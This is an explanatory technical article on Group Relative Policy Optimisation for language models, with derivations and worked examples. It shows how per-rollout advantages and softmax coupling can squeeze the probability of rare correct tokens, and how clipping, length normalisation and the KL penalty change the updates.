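# Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) and the suppression of rare tokens

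## How GRPO scores answers and updates a language model

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning large language models. For each training prompt, the model writes several answers and a scoring rule grades them. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for training a mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has since become a standard way to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

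GRPO gives each answer a single score, which applies to every word in it. A word that the model rarely picks appears in few graded answers, so its future probability can depend on just a few scores and on how the probabilities of more likely competing words change. If training makes rare words even less likely when they lead to correct answers, the model may end up with a narrower range of solutions than it started with.

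### Tokens, logits and entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid s)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

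Here $s$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A sampler draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network then computes new probabilities from the longer text. The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

A rare token is one to which the current model gives low probability in its context. "Suppose" is a common English word, but it is a rare token at any point where the model gives it one chance in a thousand. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and 6.9 for one in a thousand. Entropy is the average surprisal of the whole next-token distribution,

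$$H(s)=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(v\mid s)$$

and it is low when the model is nearly certain. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has 99% of the probability and another has the remaining 1%, the entropy is 0.06.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning calls the model a policy. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, spell out the correspondence: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is a score for the complete answer. A complete answer sampled during training is a rollout. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is an average over every answer the model could write. Nobody can compute that average directly. A standard identity turns its gradient into something that a sample can estimate:

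$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

In practice the trainer samples some answers to the prompt $x$ and, for each one, pushes up the log-probability of all its tokens $y_t$ in proportion to the reward $R$. This policy gradient is right on average but very noisy, so trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero under the model's own distribution. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, and the update pushes tokens up if their advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

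In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or running tests on code. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a common reason for preferring such checks: a learned reward model adds noise that could dominate the training signal.

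### What GRPO removed, and who uses it now

GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the earlier standard for this kind of training. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, or critic, a second network that predicts from each partial answer how much reward is still to come, so each token gets its own advantage. Shao and colleagues replaced the critic's predictions with the average reward of the group as the baseline, and kept the rest of PPO. They dropped the critic because it is usually about as large as the model being trained, which adds to the memory and computation needed, and because the reward typically arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for the earlier ones.

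The first reported GRPO run fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition-level MATH benchmark. The rewards came from a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1 popularised the use of GRPO with verifiable rewards in 2025.

By 2026 GRPO was the default method in published work on reasoning. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, calls GRPO the de facto choice for reasoning, and *PaperGym* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant form of post-training for reasoning. These are passing remarks rather than counts of usage, but training recipes also suggest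 that GRPO is widely used. Mellum 2's two reinforcement learning stages both used a variation of GRPO. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compares GRPO with three successors while scaling reinforcement learning to a trillion parameters. Outside mathematics and code, *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) applies GRPO to 49,275 medical and scientific reasoning examples.

However, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift during 2026 towards training many specialist models and merging them by distillation, so large-scale reinforcement learning is no longer the single main focus it was in 2025. The evidence also comes from developers who publish, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that cutting-edge research often stays hidden inside large technology companies.

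### The objective, term by term

For a question $q$, the model as it stands, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ rollouts $o_1,\dots,o_G$. The trainer then changes the parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\big)\Big],\qquad C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

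where $i$ runs over the rollouts and $t$ over the tokens of each one, $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, $\hat A_i$ is its advantage, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its $t$-th token, and $D_{i,t}$ measures drift from a reference model. The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are settings that the developer picks.

The $G$ rollouts form the group. Bay and Yearick note that developers mostly set $G$ to 8 or 16 by convention, not by calculation. The advantage compares each rollout's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

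$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If seven of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.875)/0.331, or about +0.38, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.875)/0.331, or about −2.65. If only one rollout is correct, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. In general, with $k$ correct out of $G$, a correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$.

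| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Standard deviation of rewards | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

(These figures divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation. Software that divides by $G-1$ shrinks all the advantages by about 6%.)

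When all eight rewards are equal, the numerator is zero for every rollout. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so the advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time produces eight failures in about 66% of groups. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no reward signal at 44% for $G=8$.

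The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the seven small rewards in the example exactly balance the one large penalty. Bay and Yearick show that, leaving aside length normalisation and the drift penalty, the first update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. A lopsided group therefore has less total influence than an evenly split one (0.33 against 0.50), even though its one outlying answer has the largest individual advantage in magnitude. Without the division by the standard deviation, the gap would be proportionally wider (0.11 against 0.25). Some researchers regard the extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias and remove the division. Lambert notes a drawback of removing it, since a group with a single success may come from the kind of hard problem a model can learn most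 from.

The importance ratio is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

The probability ratio equals 1 at the first step on a fresh batch, because the model being trained is still identical to the one that generated the rollouts. Each token therefore contributes the ordinary policy gradient term, $\hat A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The ratio moves away from 1 once the trainer takes further steps on the same rollouts. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common.

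Clipping limits how far those further steps can go. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a failed rollout stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping applies only when the token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has risen although the advantage is negative, the full gradient still pushes it back down. A token that started at a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6, and one that started at 0.001 reaches it at 0.0012, so a rare token has far less room to rise in absolute terms. Updates from other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability. In the original DeepSeekMath run, Shao and colleagues made only one update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

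The factor $1/L_i$, called length normalisation, gives every rollout the same total weight, so a token in a short answer counts for more than a token in a long one. In a numerical example from Lambert, two answers have the same advantage, but each token receives a gradient of 0.25 in the four-token answer and 0.14 in the seven-token answer. Penalties are also divided by length, so each token in a wrong answer of a thousand tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of a hundred.

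Last comes the optional KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It discourages drift from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. Shao and colleagues estimate it at each sampled token as

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

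which is zero when the two models agree. The estimate is lopsided in a way that matters for rare tokens. If a sampled token has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the penalty is 6.7, and if it has risen tenfold, the penalty is 1.4. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. *MechVQA* (2026), which trains models to read mechanical drawings, uses 0.01, with ten rollouts per prompt and $\varepsilon=0.2$. Many reasoning recipes now leave the term out, among them *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), both in order to encourage exploration. Without it, nothing in the objective refers to the probabilities that the model had before training.

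The best-known variants each change a few of these terms:

- DAPO, which *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards silent groups, allows a higher upper clipping limit, weights all tokens equally whatever the length of their answer, and drops the KL penalty.
- Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation and replaces the rollout's own length with a fixed constant.
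- CISPO caps the importance ratio as a weight, so that a token beyond the limit still contributes to the update.
- GSPO computes one ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token.

All four keep a single advantage per rollout.

### One score for every token

The advantage $\hat A_i$ in the objective has no token index because GRPO computes it once per rollout and copies it to every position. Suppose the eighth answer in the group with seven correct answers contains an unusual but valid substitution, then an arithmetic slip on the last line. The substitution's tokens get −2.65, the same as the slip's. If one of the seven correct answers contains a false step that happens to cancel out, that step's tokens get +0.38. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation in language models, lists this as one of GRPO's main limitations, because a single number for the whole sequence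 makes it extremely difficult to tell which tokens contributed to the result.

Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow it. A program that checks only the final answer cannot score intermediate steps, so RLVR normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

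Copying an answer's score to all its tokens is not in itself unfair to any token. The natural measure of a token's merit is how much picking it changes the chance of a correct answer, which is what a perfect critic would calculate. Suppose the model succeeds half the time from some point in a solution, and picking a certain token there raises the chance to 80%, so the token's merit is +0.3. Under GRPO, the token receives the score of a correct answer 80% of the time and of an incorrect one 20% of the time, and over enough samples the plain policy gradient would recover its merit. But if the model picks the token once in a thousand visits, it appears in only about one in 125 groups of eight, even if every rollout passes through that point. On average, a fifth of those few appearances bring a penalty. In the groups between, updates to competing tokens also change its probability through the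 softmax. Division by the standard deviation, clipping and length normalisation make GRPO differ further from the plain policy gradient.

So the question is whether GRPO lowers rare tokens more than their merit warrants, and if it does, whether that explains why a model's outputs narrow during training. Entropy tracks the narrowing at the level of single tokens. For whole answers researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

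$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

so a problem with a 5% success rate has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. The two figures can move in opposite directions. A model that solves each of two problems 40% of the time has an average pass@1 of 40% and a pass@64 of nearly 100%. If training makes the first problem certain and the second impossible, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%.

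## Derivation: what one sampled token does to the probabilities of all the others

Suppose the sampler draws token $a$ at some point in a rollout that ends up with advantage $A$. At the first step on a fresh batch, this one token adds $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to the update, leaving length normalisation aside. To see what that does to the other tokens, take the logarithm of the softmax formula:

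$$\log\pi_a = z_a-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Raising $z_a$ by a small amount raises the first term by the same amount and the second term by $\pi_a$ times as much. Raising any other logit $z_v$ leaves the first term alone and raises the second by $\pi_v$ times as much. A step of size $\eta$ along the gradient therefore changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_v=\eta A\,(\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi_v)$$

where $\mathbf 1[v=a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. So the sampled token's logit changes by $\eta A(1-\pi_a)$, and every other logit changes by $-\eta A\pi_v$. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, points out that these changes always add up to zero. Whatever the sampled token's logit gains, the other logits lose between them, and the likeliest of them lose most. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, obtain the same two expressions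 from a simplified form of GRPO's own loss.

### Why rare tokens move most

The factor $1-\pi_a$ is close to 1 for a rare token and close to 0 for a token the model was almost sure to pick. The one wrong answer in the earlier group of eight had an advantage of −2.65. If the unusual substitution in that answer had a probability of 0.01, the update cuts its logit by $2.62\eta$. The logit of a routine token with a probability of 0.95 in the same answer falls by only $0.13\eta$, about a twentieth as much.

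The same factor applies to rewards, so sampling a rare token has a large effect on its logit whether the answer is correct or incorrect. In one of the seven correct answers, where the advantage is +0.38, a sampled token's logit rises by $0.37\eta$ if its probability is 0.01 and by $0.02\eta$ if its probability is 0.95.

Li also works out the size of the whole change, taking all the logits together:

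$$\lVert\Delta z\rVert=\eta|A|\sqrt{1-2\pi_a+C},\qquad C=\sum_v\pi_v^2$$

$C$ is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It equals 0.25 for four equally likely tokens and approaches 1 as one token's probability approaches 1. The logits change most when the model is nearly certain of one token and the sampler draws another, and they barely change when it draws the near-certain token. He and colleagues note that the factor $1-\pi_a$ averages $1-C$ over the possible draws. This average is 0.75 when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.02 when one token has 99% of the probability and another has the rest. Most of the change in logits therefore comes at points where the model was uncertain.

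Some papers give a much larger figure for rare tokens. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures the gradient with respect to the probability itself, which has size $1/\pi_a$. This is 100 for a token with probability 0.01 and about 1 for a token with probability 0.95. The softmax cancels most of that difference, because a small change in a token's logit changes its probability by only $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ times as much. Multiplying the two factors gives $1-\pi_a$, which never exceeds 1. The network outputs logits, so the bounded figure is the relevant one here.

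Heavy penalties on rare tokens matter more because good tokens receive them too. Yu and colleagues checked this on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, using a model trained with GRPO. A separate language model split each answer into steps and labelled each step as correct or incorrect, without being told whether the final answer was right. In the wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were locally correct, and GRPO penalises all of them. In the right answers, 6.6% of the steps contained errors, and GRPO rewards those steps. The labels may be wrong, and a valid step can still lead nowhere useful, so not all of the 51.5% deserved a reward. But a wrong final answer is weak evidence against any particular step in it.

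### From logits to probabilities

A token's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others, so the logit can rise while the probability falls. For a small step, the change in a token's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the average change in all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Write $p_s$ for the probability of the sampled token and $p_i$ for that of some other token $i$. The weighted average is $\eta A(p_s-C)$, and token $i$'s own logit changes by $-\eta Ap_i$. Subtracting one from the other gives

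$$\Delta\log p_i=\eta A\,(C-p_s-p_i),\qquad \Delta p_i=\eta A\,p_i\,(C-p_s-p_i)$$

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the second of these formulas and uses it to classify tokens. For the sampled token itself, the bracket has an extra 1, so its log-probability changes by $\eta A(1+C-2p_s)$. This bracket is never negative, so a positive $A$ never lowers the sampled token's log-probability.

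When the sampled token is rewarded, an unsampled token $i$ loses probability if $p_s+p_i$ is above $C$ and gains probability if it is below. When the sampled token is penalised, the directions reverse. Penalising one token can therefore lower the probability of an unsampled token, and rewarding one can raise it.

YSS and colleagues call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least $C$, and a valley otherwise. The most likely token is always a peak, because $C$ is a weighted average of the probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them. By the same reasoning, the least likely token is a valley unless all the candidate tokens are equally likely. They measured three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that sampled tokens were peaks far more often than valleys.

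If the sampled token is a peak, $C-p_s$ is zero or negative, so a reward lowers the probability of every other token and a penalty raises it. The sampled token must be a valley for some unsampled tokens to rise while others fall.

A token can be a valley without being rare. If one token has a probability of 0.6, then $C$ is at least 0.36, so a token at 0.3 is a valley. A token at 0.1 is a peak if the remaining 0.9 is spread over ninety tokens at 0.01 each, because $C$ is then only 0.019.

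### One context worked through

For example, a model might reach a point in a solution where it has three possible tokens and the choice determines whether the answer is right. A common correct token has a probability of 0.6, a rare correct token has 0.1, and a wrong token has 0.3. The model succeeds 70% of the time from here, so the reward minus its mean is +0.3 for either correct token and −0.7 for the wrong one. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, 0.46, which would multiply every change below by about 2.2 without reversing any of them. The sum of squares $C$ is 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.46. The common token's probability is above $C$, so it is a peak, and the other two are below $C$, so they are valleys.

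The table gives the change in each token's log-probability, in units of $\eta$, for each token that the sampler might draw.

| Token sampled | Advantage | Common correct token (0.6) | Rare correct token (0.1) | Wrong token (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | +0.3 | +0.078 | −0.072 | −0.132 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | +0.308 | −0.042 | −0.602 |
| Rare correct | +0.3 | −0.072 | +0.378 | +0.018 |

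When the sampler draws the common correct token, the rare correct token loses $0.072\eta$, although it would have earned the same reward. The wrong token loses more, $0.132\eta$, but only because it is more probable. The formula for unsampled tokens does not depend on whether they lead to right answers, so a correct token and a wrong token with the same probability lose the same amount.

When the sampler draws the rare correct token, that token gains $0.378\eta$, more than five times what it loses when the model samples its common rival. But this happens in only one draw out of ten, so the net effect depends on how often each case occurs. The same draw also raises the wrong token by $0.018\eta$. YSS and colleagues point out that rewarding an unlikely token lowers the dominant one and can raise other unlikely tokens as a side effect.

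In the remaining case, the sampler draws the wrong token and the update penalises it. The common correct token then gains probability, but the rare correct token loses $0.042\eta$.

### The squeezing effect

The penalty lowers the wrong token's logit by $0.49\eta$ and adds the same total to the other two in proportion to their probabilities, with $0.42\eta$ going to the common token and $0.07\eta$ to the rare one. But the probability-weighted average of all the logits rises by $0.112\eta$, mostly because of the common token. The rare token's logit rises by less than this average, so its probability falls. The wrong token loses $0.181\eta$ of probability, the rare correct token loses $0.004\eta$, and the common token gains $0.185\eta$.

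*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the step about logits for GRPO in general. When the penalised token is not the most probable one, the most probable token's logit increases more than any other.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which studied Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, usually from a fixed dataset. Researchers had noticed that long DPO training made even the preferred answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland argued that the lost probability goes to whichever token the model already favours.

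Two parts of the effect have been proved for a softmax classifier, at any step size. The penalised token always loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains probability. The second part holds because the most likely alternative receives the largest logit increase. It therefore gains relative to every other token, and since the probabilities add up to 1, its own probability has to rise. The changes to the other tokens are described as a trend. Less likely tokens tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the distribution is already concentrated and when the penalised token was already unlikely.

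By the first-order formula, a penalty lowers a bystander's probability only if that probability and the penalised token's add up to less than $C$. If the worked example instead gave the wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the common correct token 0.3, the wrong token's advantage would be −0.4, and penalising it would raise the rare correct token by $0.096\eta$. Penalising a wrong token therefore helps the rare alternatives when it is the model's most likely token, but can hurt them when it is an unlikely one.

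When one token holds nearly all the probability, penalising a rare token can also substantially lower the probabilities of the other rare tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each, and the update penalises one of the ten. That token's log-probability falls by $1.98\eta|A|$. The log-probability of each of the other nine falls by $0.98\eta|A|$, about half as much, even though they were not sampled. These nine tokens supply about four-fifths of the probability that the dominant token gains.

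Ren and Sutherland's simulation shows the same contrast. They built a classifier with 50 possible outputs and applied one large penalty:

- With all outputs near 0.02, the lost probability spread evenly over the others.
- With a few strong favourites, penalising the strongest moved its probability to the other favourites and left the unlikely outputs nearly unchanged.
- With the same favourites, penalising an output at about 0.00001 raised the strongest favourite and pushed down everything else, including the other favourites.

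They then looked for the effect in six language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, nearly all the answers they tracked became less likely. In one run, the total log-probability of the tokens the model ranked first rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They also tried fine-tuning the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the later penalties would no longer fall on unlikely text. This weakened the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT judged the resulting model better than the one trained without this step in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the falling probabilities alone, because changing the supposed cause changed the result.

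The effect is likely to be weaker in GRPO. A DPO dataset can penalise text that the model would almost never write, on every pass. GRPO penalises only tokens that the model has sampled, so a token with probability 0.00001 can be penalised at most about once in 100,000 visits to its context. Ren and Sutherland make a similar argument for why preference training works better on a model's own samples. They also note that raising a rewarded token's logit can cancel the side effects of a penalty in the same context. This can happen in GRPO at the first token of an answer, where all the rollouts in a group share the same context. The group's advantages sum to zero, so if the answers are equally long, the $-\eta A\pi_v$ terms cancel and the unsampled tokens' logits don't change. Their probabilities can still change, because the sampled tokens' logits do. Later in the answers, the rollouts diverge,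 and a context may appear in only one of them, so nothing offsets a penalty there.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, nevertheless argue that squeezing is a key cause of narrowing under GRPO. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math models and found that pass@128 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, did not rise steadily during training. The squeezing effect could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary rewards, and the pass@128 curve alone cannot show which was responsible. In the worked example, the rare correct token loses more when the common correct token is rewarded ($0.072\eta$) than when the wrong token is penalised ($0.042\eta$), and the model samples the common token twice as often.

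### The same text cut into different tokens

A vocabulary usually offers several ways to write the same text, although the derivation so far treats the token as the natural unit of choice. In the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, for example, "The" can be written as one token or as "T" followed by "he". The division matters because the softmax makes tokens compete within one context, so dividing the text differently changes which tokens compete.

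Suppose the two correct options in the worked example both begin with the letter "b", the wrong one begins with "a", and a different tokeniser splits each option after its first letter. The model now chooses first between "b", with probability 0.7, and "a", with probability 0.3. Penalising "a" with the same advantage of −0.7 raises the log-probability of "b" by $0.294\eta$. The rollout never reaches the choice between the two continuations of "b", so without shared parameters their conditional probabilities stay the same. The rare correct option therefore gains $0.294\eta$, whereas with the original tokeniser it lost $0.042\eta$ for the same text, starting probabilities and reward.

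Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, prove a general version of this for a model that stores a separate table of logits for each tokenisation. When two possible texts begin the same way and the sampled text begins differently, an update does not change the ratio of the two texts' probabilities if the texts are split into several tokens, but it does if each whole text is one token, unless the two are equally likely. They also show that no choice of weights on the sampled tokens makes the two updates agree unless both updates are zero, so length normalisation, importance ratios and clipping cannot fix the mismatch.

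They also measured the difference in real networks. Starting from a checkpoint of Qwen2.5-0.5B learning three-digit addition, they computed an update from eight rollouts. They then split one randomly chosen token in each rollout, about one token in 25, and recomputed the update. This moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with different rollouts did. With a third of the tokens split, the figure was 0.945. Splitting the earliest possible token in each rollout had 1.65 times the effect of splitting the latest.

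The changes were partly consistent across batches, so they would not fully average out. With a third of the tokens split, the changes from different batches had an average alignment of 0.145 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), compared with about 0.01 for the changes caused by swapping batches. The sensitivity persisted under all five training objectives tested, including GRPO's clipped objective without the KL penalty.

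The practical effect may be small. When Dong and Qin decoded rollouts to text and encoded them again, as some training systems do, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. They also trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of rollouts for GSM8K, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on unsplit tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. They did not measure how splitting affects rare tokens in particular. In the derivation, whether a penalty squeezes a rare continuation depends partly on how the vocabulary divides the text.

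### Limits of the derivation

The formulas describe a single draw in a single context. In a real answer, an early token determines which later contexts the model reaches, so the probability of a whole solution depends on many such updates. The formulas also hold only for the first step on a batch, before importance ratios and clipping affect the update.

The conversion to probabilities assumes a small step, and larger steps make the squeezing worse. With $\eta=0.1$, penalising the wrong token changes the rare correct token's log-probability by exactly −0.0050, where the formula gives −0.0042. With $\eta=1$, the exact change is −0.116, where the formula gives −0.042. Here $\eta$ is the size of a step taken directly on the logits, not the optimiser's learning rate, which can produce logit steps of very different sizes in different contexts.

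The largest omission is that a neural network computes the logits for every context from the same parameters, so an update in one context changes predictions in others. Ren and Sutherland express this with an extra factor, the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the outputs for another. In their simplest illustration, training a network to label an image as a 4 also raises the probability it gives to the label 4 for images of a 9.

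The same spillover appears in language models. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on preferred answers, paraphrases outside the training data became more likely at first and then less likely, while random strings of words became less likely throughout. In a later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), generic English sentences written by ChatGPT tended to start losing probability sooner than preferred answers to other questions, which resemble the training answers more. A rare correct token in GRPO could likewise become more likely because the model earned rewards for similar reasoning on another problem, or less likely because similar reasoning failed there. The single-context formula leaves out both effects.

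## Derivation: the average update, and when a rare correct token loses probability

In the worked example, two of the three possible draws lower the rare correct token's probability, and the third raises it. Whether GRPO systematically suppresses such tokens depends on the average update, which weights the update from each draw by how often the model makes that draw.

Let $A_v$ be the average advantage of the rollouts that pick token $v$ at this point, and let $\bar A=\sum_u\pi_uA_u$ be the mean advantage over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The model draws $v$ with probability $\pi_v$, and each such draw adds $\eta A_v$ to the token's logit. Every draw, whichever token $u$ it produces, also subtracts $\eta A_u\pi_v$. On average,

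$$\mathbb E[\Delta z_v]=\eta\pi_vA_v-\eta\pi_v\sum_u\pi_uA_u=\eta\,\pi_v\,(A_v-\bar A)$$

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result in different notation for GRPO and similar methods.

If the choice of token has no effect on the reward, every $A_v$ equals $\bar A$ and the average change is zero for every token, however rare. For example, where every continuation fails, a penalty sharply lowers a rare token's logit on the few occasions when the model samples it. Penalties on other tokens raise its logit slightly the rest of the time, and the two effects cancel on average. So GRPO has no built-in bias against rare tokens, at least on the first step on a batch, before clipping matters, and ignoring length normalisation. Single updates still move the probabilities at random, and small groups add other effects.

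### Two equally good tokens

In the worked example, the reward does depend on the token. The table gives the average changes, in units of $\eta$, for that example and for a second context where the common correct token and the wrong one swap probabilities. As before, the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Context and token | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
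|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: common correct | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.18 | +0.132 |
| First: rare correct | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.03 | −0.018 |
| First: wrong | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21 | −0.258 |
| Second: common correct | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.264 |
| Second: rare correct | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | +0.144 |
| Second: wrong | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 | −0.156 |

In the first context, the rare correct token loses probability although it is as good as the common one. Its logit rises by $0.03\eta$, but the probability-weighted average of the logits rises by $0.048\eta$, mostly because of the common token. The rare token's loss of probability is small at this stage, $0.0018\eta$ compared with $0.0774\eta$ for the wrong token.

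In the second context, the rare token gains probability. The wrong token now dominates the weighted average, so the fall in its logit lowers that average by $0.084\eta$, and every other token becomes more likely.

### When the switch happens

Suppose the model succeeds with probability $q$ from this point, so that a correct token has an advantage of $1-q$ and a wrong one $-q$. Write $S_{\text{correct}}$ for the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct tokens and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ for the same sum over the wrong ones. Then a correct token with probability $r$ loses probability on average when

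$$r<S_{\text{correct}}-\frac{q}{1-q}\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

In the first context, the right-hand side is 0.37 − 0.21 = 0.16, which is above the rare token's 0.1, so the token is suppressed. In the second, it is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14, so the token is not suppressed. If the rare token stays at 0.1 and probability moves from the wrong token to the common correct one, suppression starts when the common token reaches about 0.56. For a much rarer correct token, it starts when the common token passes one half.

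Suppression starts earlier if the wrong probability is spread over many tokens, because squaring makes small probabilities much smaller. If sixty wrong tokens with probability 0.01 each replaced the single wrong token in the second context, the model would still fail 60% of the time, but the rare correct token's gain would shrink from $0.144\eta$ to $0.002\eta$.

If a token is extremely rare, with a probability of 0.001, its own logit barely changes on average, so its log-probability changes by roughly the negative of the weighted average logit change. It would fall by about $0.048\eta$ in the first context and rise by about $0.084\eta$ in the second, whether the token led to a right answer or a wrong one.

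Even when a rare correct token gains probability, it gains proportionally less than a common correct token. If both tokens have the same advantage $A$, the common token's average logit change exceeds the rare token's by $\eta(\pi_{\text{common}}-\pi_{\text{rare}})(A-\bar A)$. This difference is positive whenever the two tokens are better than average, so the ratio between their probabilities widens. This relative loss is systematic, but the rare token's probability falls in absolute terms only if the context already favours a correct answer.

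### The natural policy gradient

The factor $\pi_v$ in the average update is responsible for the widening ratio, and it depends on the choice of algorithm. The natural policy gradient, a method from 2001, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's output distribution. The ordinary gradient measures it by how far the parameters move. When the model stores a separate logit for every token in every context, the natural gradient changes each logit by $\eta A_v$, without the factor $\pi_v$. For a small step, log-probabilities then change by

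$$\Delta\log\pi_v=\eta\,(A_v-\bar A)$$

In the first context, both correct tokens gain $0.3\eta$ and the wrong one loses $0.7\eta$. The common correct token stays six times as likely as the rare one, however long training lasts.

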